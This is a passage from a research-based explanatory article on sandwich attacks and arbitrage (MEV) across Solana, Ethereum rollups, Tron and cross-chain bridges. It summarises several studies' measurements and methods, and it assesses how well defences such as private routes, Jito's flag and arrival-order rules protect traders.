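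Attackers also began to disguise their attacks. Besides using a second wallet for the sale, some split the sale into several transactions. One attacker bought a token for 2.18 SOL just before a victim did, then sold exactly half in each of two later transactions, for a profit of 0.122 SOL. A detector that looks for one purchase followed by one equal sale would miss this. The share of disguised attacks rose sharply around the closure of Jito's mempool, and split trades reached about 6% of attacks by mid-2026. Heimbach and colleagues think attackers used these disguises mainly to avoid detection.

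The change from tight to wider sandwiches is the best evidence of adaptation on Solana. Attackers kept the basic strategy and gave up the part that was easiest to trace to a producer. But wider attacks are harder to distinguish from ordinary fast trading, and the persistence rule probably doesn't exclude every false match. Since 96% of the attacks in the last period span several blocks, the evidence that sandwiching continued is weaker for 2026 than for 2024.

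The share of attacks that fell in slots run by over-represented producers dropped to 2% in that period, so a few unusually bad validators no longer account for most attacks. In 2026 Helius offered customers a way to avoid sending trades to validators linked to sandwiching. The excluded validators held only 3–4 million SOL in stake, less than 1% of the roughly 427 million that Blockworks Advisory reports as staked.

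Validators may still be leaking trades, though. The study compares producers with one another, so if most of them leaked, none would stand out. Several upcoming producers also receive each trade, so one of them could leak a trade that someone then sandwiches in another's slot.

### Axiom and the limits of a flag

As differences between validators faded, differences between trading apps became the strongest signal. These apps build and submit transactions for their users. From the second quarter of 2025, users of the Axiom app made up at least 37% of all sandwich victims. Their share of victims was 13.6 to 20.9 times their share of swaps. Similar apps, including Photon, GMGN and BullX, had smaller or briefer peaks.

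Part of the excess comes from counting bystanders as victims. When Heimbach and colleagues used only sandwiches with a single victim, Axiom's typical ratio fell from 18.9 to 8.1. That is still high, but they say their data can't establish whether the apps themselves leak trades. Apps of this type handle more trades in obscure tokens with small pools, where a sandwich can earn more, so Axiom's users could be attacked more often even if Axiom leaked nothing. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare similar trades sent through different apps, in the same pools and with the same slippage tolerance.

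Many of these apps already used a protection from Jito. A sender adds an address beginning with "jitodontfront" to a transaction, and Jito's system then rejects any bundle that puts another transaction ahead of it, as Solana's *MEV Protection* explains. Sender and searcher could put these transactions in a bundle:

| Bundle | Without the flag | With the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker buys, victim buys, attacker sells | accepted | rejected |
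| Victim buys, searcher sells | accepted | accepted |

The flag therefore blocks sandwiches but allows backruns, much like an order-flow auction. It works only inside Jito's system, and Solana's *How to Protect Transactions from MEV with Jito* tells developers to send flagged transactions there instead of through standard nodes. An attacker who sends the purchase and sale as separate transactions outside Jito doesn't break the rule.

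Jito launched the flag on April 17, 2025. From then until June 2026, Axiom set it on 98.5% of its 21.5 million sandwiched trades. The flagged trades appear in 5.02 million sandwiches, more than four per sandwich on average, so most were probably caught in sandwiches aimed at other trades. Only 16.5% of the sandwiches included a tip to Jito, the usual sign of a bundle, which suggests that most attackers used a route the flag doesn't cover.

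The flag may still have worked at its narrow task, but Axiom used it on nearly all the trades in the sample, so there is no good comparison group. It is also unclear whether attackers changed their methods because of the flag. Searchers had begun to abandon tight sandwiches, the form of attack the flag blocks, around the start of 2025, before the flag existed.

Axiom offers three protection settings. "Off" adds no protection, "Reduced" sends the trade through Jito's bundles, and "Secure", the recommended setting, also restricts the trade to an approved list of validators. Heimbach and colleagues found the high attack rate hard to reconcile with the idea that these settings protect a trade all the way from app to block.

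### Pending trades for sale

Validators came under suspicion again in September 2026, after the period covered by the study's data. Wise (2026) reported in *Quants are paying $4,000 a month to front-run Solana trades* that the validator company Everstake was selling a feed of pending Solana trades for $4,000 a month. Andrei Vacariu of Corvus Labs alleged that other validators received at least 10 SOL a month, about $1,000, to copy their incoming trades to Everstake before producing a block. He traced payments to several validators, including more than 950 SOL to one since July.

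Vacariu said buyers could use the feed for sandwich attacks. Everstake replied that it filters out such activity and doesn't encourage it. The payments don't show how customers used the data, but the feed lets them see other people's trades before those trades execute, as Jito's relay once did.

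## 2023 to 2026: hidden queues and arrival-order rules on rollups and Tron

Solana sends each trade to several upcoming block producers, but on most rollups the wallet sends the signed trade to an RPC endpoint, which passes it only to the sequencer. Nobody else should see the trade until it appears in a block. The user still has to trust the companies running the endpoint and the sequencer, since both can read the trade.

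Searchers on these rollups also can't bundle transactions, so a sandwich attacker has to send the purchase and the sale separately and hope they land on either side of a trade the attacker normally can't see.

### Patterns that look like sandwiches

Gogol, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *How to Serve Your Sandwich?*, searched five rollups for sandwiches between January and September 2025. They looked for cases where one sender made two opposite trades in the same pool and block, and someone else traded between them in the same direction as the first trade. They found 54,527 matches, 50,952 of them on Base.

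Most of these matches were probably accidental. A sandwich attacker normally sells what it has just bought, so its two trades should be about the same size, but the sizes were within 10% of each other in only 14% of the matches on Base and 25% on Arbitrum. Gogol and colleagues conclude that about 95% of the patterns fail basic economic checks. The senders also look more like general trading bots than sandwich specialists. The median sender on Base made 14 apparent sandwiches in nine months while sending more than 6,000 transactions a day.

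The median match lost money on all five rollups, from $0.44 on ZKsync to $2.23 on Base, but these figures come from a formula that wrongly counts the attacker's own effect on the price as a cost. Without a victim, the attacker's sale would undo its purchase, apart from fees. For the sandwich in the earlier worked example, the formula gives a gain of 75 USDC instead of 299. It also implies that the best frontrun is half the size of the victim's trade. In the exact calculation without fees, profit rises with the size of the frontrun until the frontrun uses up the victim's slippage tolerance.

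Correcting the formula wouldn't make the typical match profitable. Even before the mistaken deduction, the median gain was less than a third of a cent. Nearly all of the estimated loss is pool fees. The median first trade on Base was about $2,230, and a 0.05% fee paid twice on that amount comes to $2.23.

Gogol and colleagues also estimate that an attacker has only a 5–20% chance of landing both trades in the right places. They multiply three probabilities: that both trades enter the same batch, that no other transaction disrupts their order, and that network delays don't disrupt the timing. They assumed the inputs instead of measuring them. The block times they assumed, 200 to 500 milliseconds, suit Arbitrum, but Base produced one block every two seconds until July 2025, when it began splitting blocks into 200-millisecond parts. The estimate therefore applies less well to Base for most of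 the period they studied.

### Three bursts on Base and none on Arbitrum

Heimbach and colleagues counted only persistent bots but included attacks that span several blocks. All 1,889 attacks they found on Base occurred in three short bursts.

| Period | Bots | Attacks | Profit before fees | How the bots probably knew of the trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 1 | 202 | $1,885 | Leaked transactions |
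| February–March 2025 | 1 | 239 | $206 | Predictable victims |
| April–May 2026 | 2 | 1,448 | $941 | Predictable victims, perhaps with some leaks |

The 2023 burst lasted 16 days and coincided with a leak of pending transactions from some RPC endpoints. In all 199 single-block attacks, the bot's sale copied the victim's fee settings exactly. The victims used 128 different combinations of settings, so the bot must have seen their transactions or had a very similar source of information. The attacks stopped around the time developers fixed the leak.

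The predictable wallets in the 2025 burst were buying newly created tokens, and the same source funded both the wallets and the tokens' creators. The attacker was therefore exploiting someone else's automated scheme rather than ordinary traders. In 2026, 64 wallets in seven groups with linked funding sent about three-quarters of the victims' transactions. One group made 284 trades, five or six blocks apart, in a pool of ETH and a token called DUAL. The attackers could predict when it would trade, and because it set no minimum price, they faced no slippage limit.

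The two studies barely overlap on Base. During the nine months that Gogol and colleagues covered, Heimbach and colleagues found only one persistent bot there. It always attacked across blocks, so a search within single blocks would have missed it. None of the thousands of same-block matches came from a bot that met the persistence rule, which supports the view that nearly all of those matches were accidental.

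The Base total depends on the persistence rule. It rises from 1,889 to 9,144 if sandwiches have to make up only a tenth of a bot's swaps instead of a quarter. The Arbitrum result is firmer because no bot there qualified under any threshold that Heimbach and colleagues tried.

### Paying for speed

Base orders transactions mainly by fee, while Arbitrum orders them by arrival time, so a searcher on Arbitrum can't outbid a transaction that got there first. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a race for speed. When a trade opens a price gap, rival bots see it in the same block, and the first to reach the sequencer takes the profit. Searchers therefore have reason to spend money on faster servers and connections instead of bids, or on duplicate transactions in the hope that one arrives first.

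Arbitrum began selling some of this advantage on April 17, 2025. Its Timeboost system auctions an express lane to the sequencer. Bids are sealed, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

*Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (Agostino Capponi and Brian Zhu, 2025) studied Timeboost by comparing the change in duplicate submissions on Arbitrum with the change in a control group. According to *Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026), the study found that Timeboost reduced duplicates and turned some of the wasted spending into platform revenue.

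The arrival-order rule changed how searchers competed for arbitrage but didn't end the competition. Searchers who couldn't buy a position paid for speed instead, and Arbitrum then started charging them for it directly. The user whose trade created the price gap gets the same price either way.

Timeboost's fast lane doesn't reveal pending trades, which a bot needs to see to sandwich them. Heimbach and colleagues' data cover more than 14 months after Timeboost's launch and show no persistent sandwich bot on Arbitrum.

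### An arrival-order rule with a public queue

Tron, a separate blockchain, also orders transactions by arrival, but anyone can ask its nodes for their lists of pending transactions. An attacker can therefore overtake a trade without any block producer breaking the rule:

1. The attacker keeps checking many nodes, so it learns of a trade soon after the user sends it.
2. It sends its own purchase to the block producer over a faster route.
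3. If the purchase arrives before the user's trade, the producer runs it first, as the rule requires.
4. The attacker sends its sale a moment later.

Heimbach and colleagues consider such races a plausible explanation for the 38,567 sandwiches they found on Tron, but they can't prove it from their data. If some producers were breaking the rule to help attackers, more of the attacks should appear in those producers' blocks, but the attacks were spread almost evenly across producers. The trades' positions also suggest that attackers had only rough control over where their trades landed. The purchase typically ran 13 places ahead of the victim's trade and the sale 23 places behind it, whereas in sandwiches of public trades on Ethereum, the attacker's trades are usually right next to the victim's.

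The attacks earned about $901,000 before transaction fees and $643,000 after them, so the attackers kept 71%, before paying for servers and fast connections. In October 2024, searchers sandwiching on Ethereum kept only about 4% because they had to bid against one another. Under Tron's rule, attackers can't buy a position, and these attackers also had few rivals. Twelve bots, probably run by four operators, made all the attacks. Nine of the bots appear to belong to one operator, and no two of those nine ever attacked the same pool.

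Heimbach and colleagues report that Tron has said its rule stops about 98% of frontrunning and that the remaining bots mostly fail. They dispute this because the twelve bots had success rates between 74% and 96%. But those rates leave out attempts in which the attacker's purchase arrived after the victim's trade, since these produce no sandwich to count. The data show that tens of thousands of attacks got past the rule, but not what share it stopped.

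| | Who can normally read pending trades | Order of transactions | Sandwiches, July 2023 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tron | Anyone | Arrival | 38,567 |
| Base | Endpoint and sequencer | Mainly fee | 1,889 |
| Arbitrum | Endpoint and sequencer | Arrival, with a paid fast lane since April 2025 | 0 |

The table suggests that hiding trades protects users better than ordering them by arrival, though these chains differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of each rule. Base's most profitable burst of extraction also came when its hidden trades leaked.

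### Searching by sending transactions

Arbitrage bots can work without seeing the queue because they don't need to know which trade is coming. They can keep sending transactions that each look for a price gap when they run. This is speculative MEV, which Solmaz and colleagues call optimistic MEV. A bot they traced on Base works like this:

1. The operator sends a transaction to the bot's contract without knowing whether there is anything to gain.
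2. When the transaction runs, the contract reads the current prices in several pools.
3. The contract checks whether it could trade through those pools and end up with more of the token it started with.
4. If it can, it makes the trades immediately. Otherwise it stops, and the operator loses only the transaction fee.

Solmaz and colleagues traced two transactions sent to this contract. One found no price gap and stopped. The other bought a token called TYBG with ETH and sold it for more ETH. Of the contract's 23.2 million transactions, only 60,315 included a trade, or about one in 384. An operator on Optimism, another rollup, sent the same instructions nearly eight million times.

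On Ethereum, where bots usually calculate the trade in advance, 95.8% of the arbitrage transactions in the study's sample led to a trade. On rollups, the share was much lower:

| | Arbitrage transactions that led to a trade | Arbitrage bots' share of all gas, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum | 52.6% | 7% |
| Optimism | 12% | 55% |
| Base | 6.3% | 51% |

The bots used more than half of the gas on Base and Optimism but paid only 23% and 17% of the transaction fees, partly because they could bid low. On a chain that orders by fee, a low bid puts a probe late in the block, where it can catch price gaps opened by earlier trades. Wang and colleagues found that probing bots on Base used only 42% of their gas in the first half of each block.

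Solmaz and colleagues list several reasons for the lower rate of probing on Arbitrum. A bot there can't use a low fee to wait for the end of the block, blocks are shorter, and the minimum fee is 0.01 gwei. The median bot on Optimism paid about a twentieth of that minimum.

*There Will Be Spam* (Pahari, Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2026) uses a broader measure, counting transactions that run a contract but leave the ledger unchanged apart from the fee. Between September 2023 and July 2025, these made up 37% of all transactions on Base, 24% on Optimism and less than 3% on Ethereum. Speculative MEV accounted for 68% of them on Base and 57% on Optimism, or about a quarter of all Base transactions and a seventh of all Optimism transactions. The rest included phishing attempts and ordinary trades that failed.

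### How many probes a block attracts

Wang and colleagues modelled how many probes it is worth sending. Suppose a block contains S probes and one user's trade, which opens a price gap worth r, and the transactions run in random order. The user's trade is equally likely to fall in any of S + 1 places relative to the probes. The gap goes unclaimed only if the trade comes after all of them, so on average each probe earns r / (S + 1). Bots add probes until that equals the cost of sending one, c:

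S = r / c − 1

If the gap is worth $1 and a probe costs one cent, bots send 99 probes in the block, for a total of 99 cents. If a probe costs two cents, they send 49, for a total of 98 cents. A higher fee therefore cuts the number of probes but hardly changes the bots' total spending. Wang and colleagues note that a separate model by Bruno Mazorra and co-authors, in which bots choose when to send their probes, gives the same number when there are many bots.

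Pahari and colleagues found that most speculative arbitrage bots on Base and Optimism lost money once the cost of failed probes was included. Wang and colleagues' model doesn't explain these losses, because it assumes that bots leave until the rest break even.

The model also predicts that probes take up a growing share of each increase in block capacity. Data from Base fit this prediction. Ethereum's Dencun upgrade in March 2024 made rollups much cheaper to run, and Base then raised its capacity in steps. By June 2025, gas used by probing bots had grown 184-fold and all other gas use had grown 11-fold. When Base cut its gas target from 70 million to 50 million that month, the bots' gas use fell by 34% and other gas use fell by 24%.

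Base introduced a minimum fee in December 2025 and raised it four times. Wang and colleagues compared gas use before and after each step:

| Date | New minimum (gwei) | Probing bots' gas | Other gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 5 | 0.0002 | −40% | +9% |
| December 18 | 0.0005 | −55% | +19% |
| January 23 | 0.001 | +104% | −6% |
| February 3 | 0.002 | +48% | −6% |
| February 20 | 0.005 | −20% | −3% |

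Over the whole series, the bots' share of gas fell from 27% to about 10%, and it mostly stayed below 10% from March to June 2026. Wang and colleagues suggest that volatile prices created more arbitrage in January and February, which could explain the two increases. It is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to the minimum fee. Solmaz and colleagues report that the bots were already paying a median gas price of 0.0047 gwei on Base in early 2025. If they were still paying that much in December, the first four minimums were too low to affect most of them.

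Arbitrum doubled its minimum fee to 0.02 gwei on January 9, 2026. Over the next 90 days, the bots used 23% less gas than in the previous 90, but everyone else also used 16% less, so the bots' share of gas fell only from 21.5% to 20%.

Unlike a rule against a particular kind of probe, a minimum fee applies to every transaction, so a bot can't avoid it by disguising what it does. The bot can calculate more in advance and send fewer transactions, which is what the fee is meant to encourage.

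### Why probes don't replace sandwiches

Searchers who can't sandwich trades on rollups can't use probing as a substitute. Solmaz and colleagues point out that a sandwich needs two separate transactions, whereas a probe finds and takes its profit in one. A probe can also detect a trade only by its effects after it has run, so it can backrun a user's purchase but can't buy before it.

The timing also points to a separate cause, the change in the cost of sending transactions and the space available for them. These rollups already had hidden queues when probing took off in 2024, and none of the studies found widespread sandwiching there before then. Arbitrum's queue was hidden too, yet its arbitrage bots used a far smaller share of gas than those on Base and Optimism in early 2025.

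Hidden queues did change how searchers carry out arbitrage. Pahari and colleagues explain that rollups generally have no bundling service to filter out failures, and their short blocks leave little time for the advance calculation that bots use on Ethereum, so searchers look for opportunities on the blockchain itself. This method is a close substitute for the older one and profits from the same kind of price gap. Solmaz and colleagues found that on all three rollups, bots made more arbitrage trades on days when users traded more. But the hidden queue was meant to protect users from frontrunning, not to prevent arbitrage after a trade.

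Probing does a different kind of harm. It can raise fees when blocks are full, and everyone who runs a node has to process and store the failed attempts. Wang and colleagues report that Etherscan, a service for looking up blockchain transactions, announced it would end free access to its data feed for Base because of the cost of handling so many transactions. Solmaz and colleagues compare the problem to the congestion bots once caused by bidding in Ethereum's public queue, but find it larger on rollups.

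## 2023 to 2026: arbitrage between exchanges and between chains

The probing bots on rollups profit from price gaps between pools on the same chain. Price gaps also open between systems that order trades separately, such as two blockchains, or a blockchain and a centralized exchange like Binance, where a company holds customers' money and matches their orders on its own computers. Mancino and Sevim call profit from coordinating trades across such systems cross-domain MEV and note that it can exceed what the systems would yield separately.

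Most of these trades need only a price difference and don't depend on anyone else's pending order, so hiding orders doesn't stop them. Searchers who ran out of orders to sandwich could have moved to arbitrage, but arbitrage could also have grown for other reasons.

### A price jump and a stale pool

*Where Does MEV Really Come From?* (Ladóczki, Rásonyi and Tapolcai, 2026) reports that the price of ETH on Binance jumped from $3,542 to $3,640 within one second on December 9, 2024. An AMM's price can't follow such a move until someone trades with it, and on Ethereum that trade has to wait for the next block.

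Suppose the pool from the earlier examples, with 1,000 ETH and 3,000,000 USDC, still prices ETH at 3,000 after the exchange price has jumped to 3,060.30. Ignoring fees, a searcher can make two trades:

1. It buys 9.90 ETH from the pool for 30,000 USDC, which raises the pool's price to 3,060.30.
2. Once the block confirms the purchase, it sells the 9.90 ETH on the exchange for 30,300.

This is CEX-DEX arbitrage, and the searcher makes 300 USDC. With a 0.3% pool fee, it would buy slightly less and make about 217 USDC. The searcher risks the exchange price falling before the second trade, or a rival reaching the pool first.

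The pool's liquidity providers lose 300 USDC by selling 9.90 ETH for less than it was worth, but no user gets a worse price.

### What liquidity providers lose

Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing*, gave this loss its usual name, loss-versus-rebalancing (LVR). They compare the pool with a portfolio that always holds as much ETH as the pool but trades at the market price. In the example, that portfolio would have received 30,300 USDC for its ETH while the pool received 30,000, so the LVR is 300 USDC. Liquidity providers can easily overlook this loss. In the Uniswap pool the study examined, changes in the price of ETH explained more than 99.99% of the variation in their returns.

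For any pool without fees, LVR builds up at a rate of σ²P/2 multiplied by the rate at which the pool's dollar holdings rise with the price. Here P is the price and σ is its volatility, the typical size of its daily movements. In a constant-product pool holding x ETH, the second rate is x/2. The pool's total value is V = 2Px, so the formula becomes:

LVR per day = σ² · V / 8

The example pool is worth $6 million. If volatility is 4% a day, its liquidity providers lose 0.04² × 6,000,000 / 8 = $1,200 a day.

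Fees reduce this considerably. Milionis, Moallemi and Roughgarden (2023), in *Automated Market Making and Arbitrage Profits in the Presence of Fees*, show that when fees are low and blocks are frequent, arbitrage profit is roughly LVR multiplied by the share of blocks in which a profitable trade exists. For a fee γ and n blocks a day, that share is:

1 / (1 + γ · √(2n) / σ)

At 4% volatility, with a 0.3% fee and Ethereum's 7,200 blocks a day, arbitrageurs can trade profitably in 1 / (1 + 9) of blocks, or one in ten, and make about $120 a day. If volatility doubles to 8%, they make about $870. Arbitrage profit can therefore rise sevenfold even if users send their trades the same way.

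The formula also implies that faster blocks would lower the profit. Ladóczki and colleagues doubt this would help much, because in their model most of the opportunities come from sudden price jumps, which would open gaps even with short blocks.

### Seven million trades with one visible half

Only the pool trade appears on the blockchain. Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, therefore looked for Ethereum transactions that met six conditions:

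- Nobody had seen the transaction in the public mempool.
- In at least one pool, it made the block's first swap in that direction.
- It wasn't a sandwich, a liquidation or an arbitrage completed within the blockchain.
- It wasn't a backrun from an order-flow auction.
- It didn't use a contract or bot that serves ordinary users.
- Overall, it exchanged two tokens that both trade on a major centralized exchange.

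To estimate revenue, they had to guess when each searcher made its second trade. They valued each searcher's past trades at Binance prices from one second before the block's scheduled time to ten seconds after it, and found when its typical return peaked. For the trading firm Wintermute, the peak came 1.5 seconds after the scheduled time. They assumed that each searcher always traded on the exchange at the time of its own peak. Four of the 23 main searchers had no clear peak, so the estimate leaves them out.

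The other 19 made 7,203,560 arbitrages between August 2023 and March 2025 and extracted $233.8 million, about $32 per trade or just under 0.1% of the volume traded. The estimate is an upper bound for the trades it covers, because it ignores how a searcher's own sale moves the exchange price. The filters may have missed other arbitrages.

Three searchers took 73% of the total. "Kayle" is the study's label for one it didn't identify.

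| | Extracted ($ millions) | Paid to builders | Kept | Main builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wintermute | 71.4 | 47.1 | 24.3 | rsync |
| SCP | 71.1 | 57.4 | 13.7 | beaverbuild |
| Kayle | 28.3 | 16.0 | 12.3 | Titan |

Wintermute and SCP gave their main builders nearly 90% of their arbitrage revenue in blocks that those builders produced. Both are integrated with those builders, so much of that money stayed within the same business. Wu and colleagues estimate that SCP and beaverbuild together made up to $77.7 million in those blocks, including $66.7 million for beaverbuild. Kayle appears to have had an exclusive arrangement with Titan, and the two gained market share together from June 2024. Searchers that spread their trades among several builders usually kept more of each trade's revenue but made fewer trades.

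### The same trade between two chains

Cross-chain arbitrage uses a pool on another blockchain in place of the centralized exchange. A trader who already holds tokens on both chains can buy on one and sell on the other almost at once. Other traders have to send the tokens they buy over a bridge, a service that typically locks tokens on one chain and releases the same amount on another.

*Cross-Chain Arbitrage* (Öz, Mazorra and colleagues, 2025) models this choice. In the example above, a trader with inventory makes the same 300 USDC. A trader who uses a bridge and expects the selling price to fall by 0.5% during the transfer does best with a smaller trade, for an expected profit of about 167 USDC.

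Holding inventory has its own cost if the token tends to lose value. If the token is expected to fall by 1% a day, holding 30,000 USDC worth of it costs about 300 USDC a day. One such price gap a day would barely cover this, but with ten a day, the cost falls to 30 USDC per trade. Traders therefore do better to hold inventory when a token's prices diverge often and to use a bridge when they diverge less often.

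Öz and colleagues identified completed arbitrages by matching pairs of trades on different chains. The second trade had to sell what the first had bought, to within 0.5%, and the same address or bot had to make both. They allowed up to 12 seconds between trades of major tokens against stablecoins (tokens that track the dollar) and up to an hour for other pairs.

"Cross-Chain Arbitrage: The Next Frontier of MEV in Decentralized Finance" identifies 242,535 arbitrages across nine blockchains between September 2023 and August 2024, with a volume of $868.64 million and a net profit of $8.65 million. In 66.96% of them, traders used tokens they already held on both chains. These arbitrages took a median of 9 seconds to complete, compared with 242 seconds when traders moved tokens over a bridge. The count excludes arbitrages with more than two legs, and the profit figure does not account for the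 risk of holding tokens.

This business also favours large traders. Five addresses made more than half of the trades. *When AI Agents Meet MEV* (Ye, Xu and Wu, 2026) found that ETH prices on Ethereum and Arbitrum differed by 0.044% on average in a few days of data from early 2026. A $10,000 trade would earn $4.40 from that gap before costs.

### Did sandwich protection push searchers here?

Wu and colleagues' daily count of CEX-DEX trades rose about sevenfold between the third quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, while users were moving their swaps to private routes. The timing seems to fit the nearest-unblocked-strategy claim, but many other things changed during those months, so the shared trend is only weak evidence of cause.

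The number of successful CEX-DEX searchers fell from 23 before October 2024 to 11 in early 2025. It probably should have grown if displaced sandwich bots had moved into this kind of arbitrage. Wintermute and SCP led throughout, and Kayle was active before its rise. None of these studies traced a sandwich bot's address to a leading arbitrageur. The sandwich operator jaredfromsubway.eth was still active in 2026.

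A firm could have switched from sandwiching to CEX-DEX arbitrage under a new address, but the two strategies need different resources. A CEX-DEX searcher needs capital, a fast connection to an exchange and a way to manage price risk, rather than early sight of orders. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that Wintermute and SCP also lead the competition to fill users' orders on CoW and UniswapX, which draws on similar strengths. These firms therefore work in several parts of the market, but that isn't evidence that they started in sandwiching.

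Ladóczki and colleagues offer a more direct explanation, which is that price movements alone create most of this revenue. They modelled a large Uniswap pool for ETH and the stablecoin USDT, and compared the results with its trades from September 13 to 29, 2025:

| Daily average | Swaps | Volume | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwiches | 0.4 | $90,000 | $414 |
| Arbitrage within Ethereum | 5 | $45,000 | $136 |
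| CEX-DEX arbitrage found by filters | 737 | $2.0 million | not measured |
| CEX-DEX arbitrage predicted without price jumps | 161 | $0.4 million | $48 |
| CEX-DEX arbitrage predicted with price jumps | 507 | $3.7 million | $1,454 |

They used payments to builders to estimate the pool's total MEV at about $2,030 a day. Subtracting the first two rows leaves $1,480, almost exactly what the model with jumps predicts. The model includes no sandwich victims or private routes, so displacement isn't needed to explain that amount.

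The close match is partly luck. The model's results depend heavily on the assumed gap between buying and selling prices on the exchange, and the sandwich figure is based on only a handful of attacks. Ladóczki and colleagues counted any one-second movement larger than twice the usual volatility as a jump, and estimated that jumps happen in 4.5% of seconds. But by their own calculation, ordinary random movements would cross that threshold about 4.55% of the time, so the evidence for jumps has to come from the size of the largest movements, as on December 9, 2024. Still, in both the model's and the filters' results, CEX-DEX arbitrage accounts for far more of this pool's volume than sandwiches do.

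For cross-chain arbitrage, the causes are easier to see. Öz and colleagues compared daily averages before and after the Dencun upgrade of March 2024, which cut rollup fees:

| | Before Dencun | After Dencun |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per arbitrage | $6.27 | $4.61 |
| Arbitrages per day | 548 | 788 |
| Volume per day | $1.56 million | $3.27 million |

Besides paying lower fees, arbitrageurs had more to trade against, because monthly volume on Aerodrome, an exchange on Base, rose from $229 million in February 2024 to $1.39 billion in March. Daily arbitrage volume also rose with ETH's volatility, though the correlation of 0.42 means volatility accounts for less than a fifth of the variation.

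New tokens produced shorter bursts of cross-chain arbitrage. Arbitrage in the token OMNI surged after its launch on December 22, 2023, then collapsed when the centralized exchange MEXC listed it six days later, presumably because arbitrageurs could correct its price more easily there. Traders were responding to a better market rather than to a block on the old one.

Part of the apparent shift also comes from how MEV was measured. Ladóczki and colleagues note that researchers first took MEV to be mostly sandwiches and arbitrage within a single chain, which are much easier to detect. Gupta and colleagues' data suggest that CEX-DEX arbitrage was already helping some builders win blocks in April 2023, before most users had private routes.

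However, private routes may have displaced some backruns. These routes often delay a backrun until the next block, so a CEX-DEX searcher may claim the price gap after a private trade before a bot can close it within Ethereum. Wu and colleagues' filters would count this as a new CEX-DEX arbitrage, but nobody has measured how often it happens. The user gets the same price either way, so this shift would move profit between searchers without bringing back any of the harm from sandwiches.

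### Sandwiches that start on another chain

Cross-chain sandwiches do need a victim's pending order, and bridges can reveal it. Suppose a user holds tokens on Arbitrum and wants to exchange them for another token on Ethereum through the bridge Symbiosis. The attack works like this:

1. The user's transaction runs on Arbitrum. The bridge's contract there publishes a message with the instructions for the swap on Ethereum, including the pool, the amount and the minimum the user will accept.
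2. An attacker reads the message and buys the same token on Ethereum.
3. The bridge's operators carry the message to Ethereum, and the user's swap runs at a worse price.
4. The attacker sells.

*The Walls Have Ears* found that 95% of the Symbiosis swaps it studied ran within 100 seconds of the message. In one case on Ethereum, the attacker bought seven blocks before the victim's swap and sold five blocks after it, gaining 0.034 ETH, or 21.4%, before transaction fees. An ordinary sandwich bot that attacked the same swap made 0.8%.

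The attacker can already see the swap on the first chain, so hiding it on the second doesn't help. In 79.6% of 1,461 suspected attacks on Ethereum, the victim's swap never appeared in the public mempool. A rule for ordering trades within a block doesn't help either, since the attacker's purchase is usually in an earlier block. But the attacker can't control what happens between that purchase and the victim's swap. Other people traded in the pool during most of these transfers, and a large sale could make the attack lose money.

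The study's first version, from November 2025, reported $5.27 million in profit from Symbiosis in two months. The current version covers two bridges from November 2022 to April 2026 and reports 19,390 attacks worth about $558,000, which makes the monthly average around 200 times lower.

The first method probably counted a lot of ordinary trading as attacks. It flagged 316,809 suspected attacks on only 37,649 transfers, more than eight per transfer. It could pair a purchase during a transfer with a similar-sized sale up to 100 blocks later, even when different addresses made the two trades. In a busy pool, many such pairs occur by chance, and the returns were spread almost evenly around zero, as expected from chance matches. Ye and colleagues still cited the old figure in September 2026.

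Even the revised count may include false matches. Seven of its ten most active attacking addresses were on Base, and the leading addresses made many swaps between stablecoins and ETH, which an ordinary arbitrageur might also make.

Of the cross-domain trades, this one fits the nearest-unblocked-strategy claim best. The attacker still takes money from a user's swap by trading before and after it, and has changed only how it learns of the order. But bridges published these messages for their own operators whether or not Ethereum users hid their trades, and the study doesn't link the attackers to earlier sandwich bots. The sums are also small. According to EigenPhi, jaredfromsubway.eth alone made more than ten times as much in under three months of 2023.

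Bridges could stop the leak by encrypting the message or by sending it privately to operators whom users would have to trust. Alternatively, they could publish only the tokens and the amount, and choose the pool once the message reaches the second chain. The attacker would then have to guess which pool the swap will use, which may not be hard for a token that trades in only one large pool.

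## 2024 to 2026: sandwich attacks on Ethereum's private transactions

Bridges can reveal a swap before it reaches Ethereum, but attackers also sandwiched people who traded only on Ethereum and used a private route. Heimbach and colleagues found 30,607 such attacks between July 2024 and June 2026. Seven bots, probably run by one operator, made $622,358 from them before fees and $254,566 after.

The study counted a trade as private only if Flashbots' archive of public transactions was working normally in that hour and had no record of the trade before its block. It included only bots that mainly attacked private trades, which reduced the number of bots from 31 to seven. The total therefore leaves out any private trades that the other 24 bots attacked.

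### Sandwiches with wide gaps

| | Private trades | Public trades |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 30,607 | 1.79 million |
| Bots | 7 | 195 |
| Median distance from purchase to victim (transactions) | 58 | 1 |
| Median distance from victim to sale (transactions) | 131 | 1 |
| Attacks that made money before fees | 91.9% | 98.9% |

Only 0.25% of the attacks on private trades placed the attacker's two trades directly on either side of the victim's, and more than 40% spanned several blocks. The wide gaps suggest that this operator usually knew a trade was coming but couldn't bundle it, so it sent the purchase and the sale separately.

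A wide gap costs the attacker nothing if nobody else trades in the same pool in the meantime. Somebody else did trade in 28.4% of the attacks, including 96.2% of those that lost money but only 22.4% of those that made money.

Private routes still seem to have protected most people who used them. They carried a growing majority of Ethereum's swaps in these two years, yet over the whole study there were only about 17 sandwich attacks on private transactions for every 1,000 on public ones.

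### Checking the builders

Builders are obvious suspects because they can read every private trade they receive, so Heimbach and colleagues divided each builder's share of the attacks by its share of blocks for each month from November 2025 to April 2026. Titan, which built 47.7% of the blocks, had a ratio between 1.13 and 1.24. No builder's ratio exceeded 1.37, whereas some Solana validators had included far more than their share of attacks.

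This makes it unlikely that one builder was running the attacks in its own blocks. It is weaker evidence against a leak, because a builder could have passed a trade's details to an attacker who then sent the purchase and the sale to every builder. The attacks would then have spread across builders much as they did. The published ratios also leave out 2024, when two of the bots made 13,233 of the attacks.

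### One trade in two auctions

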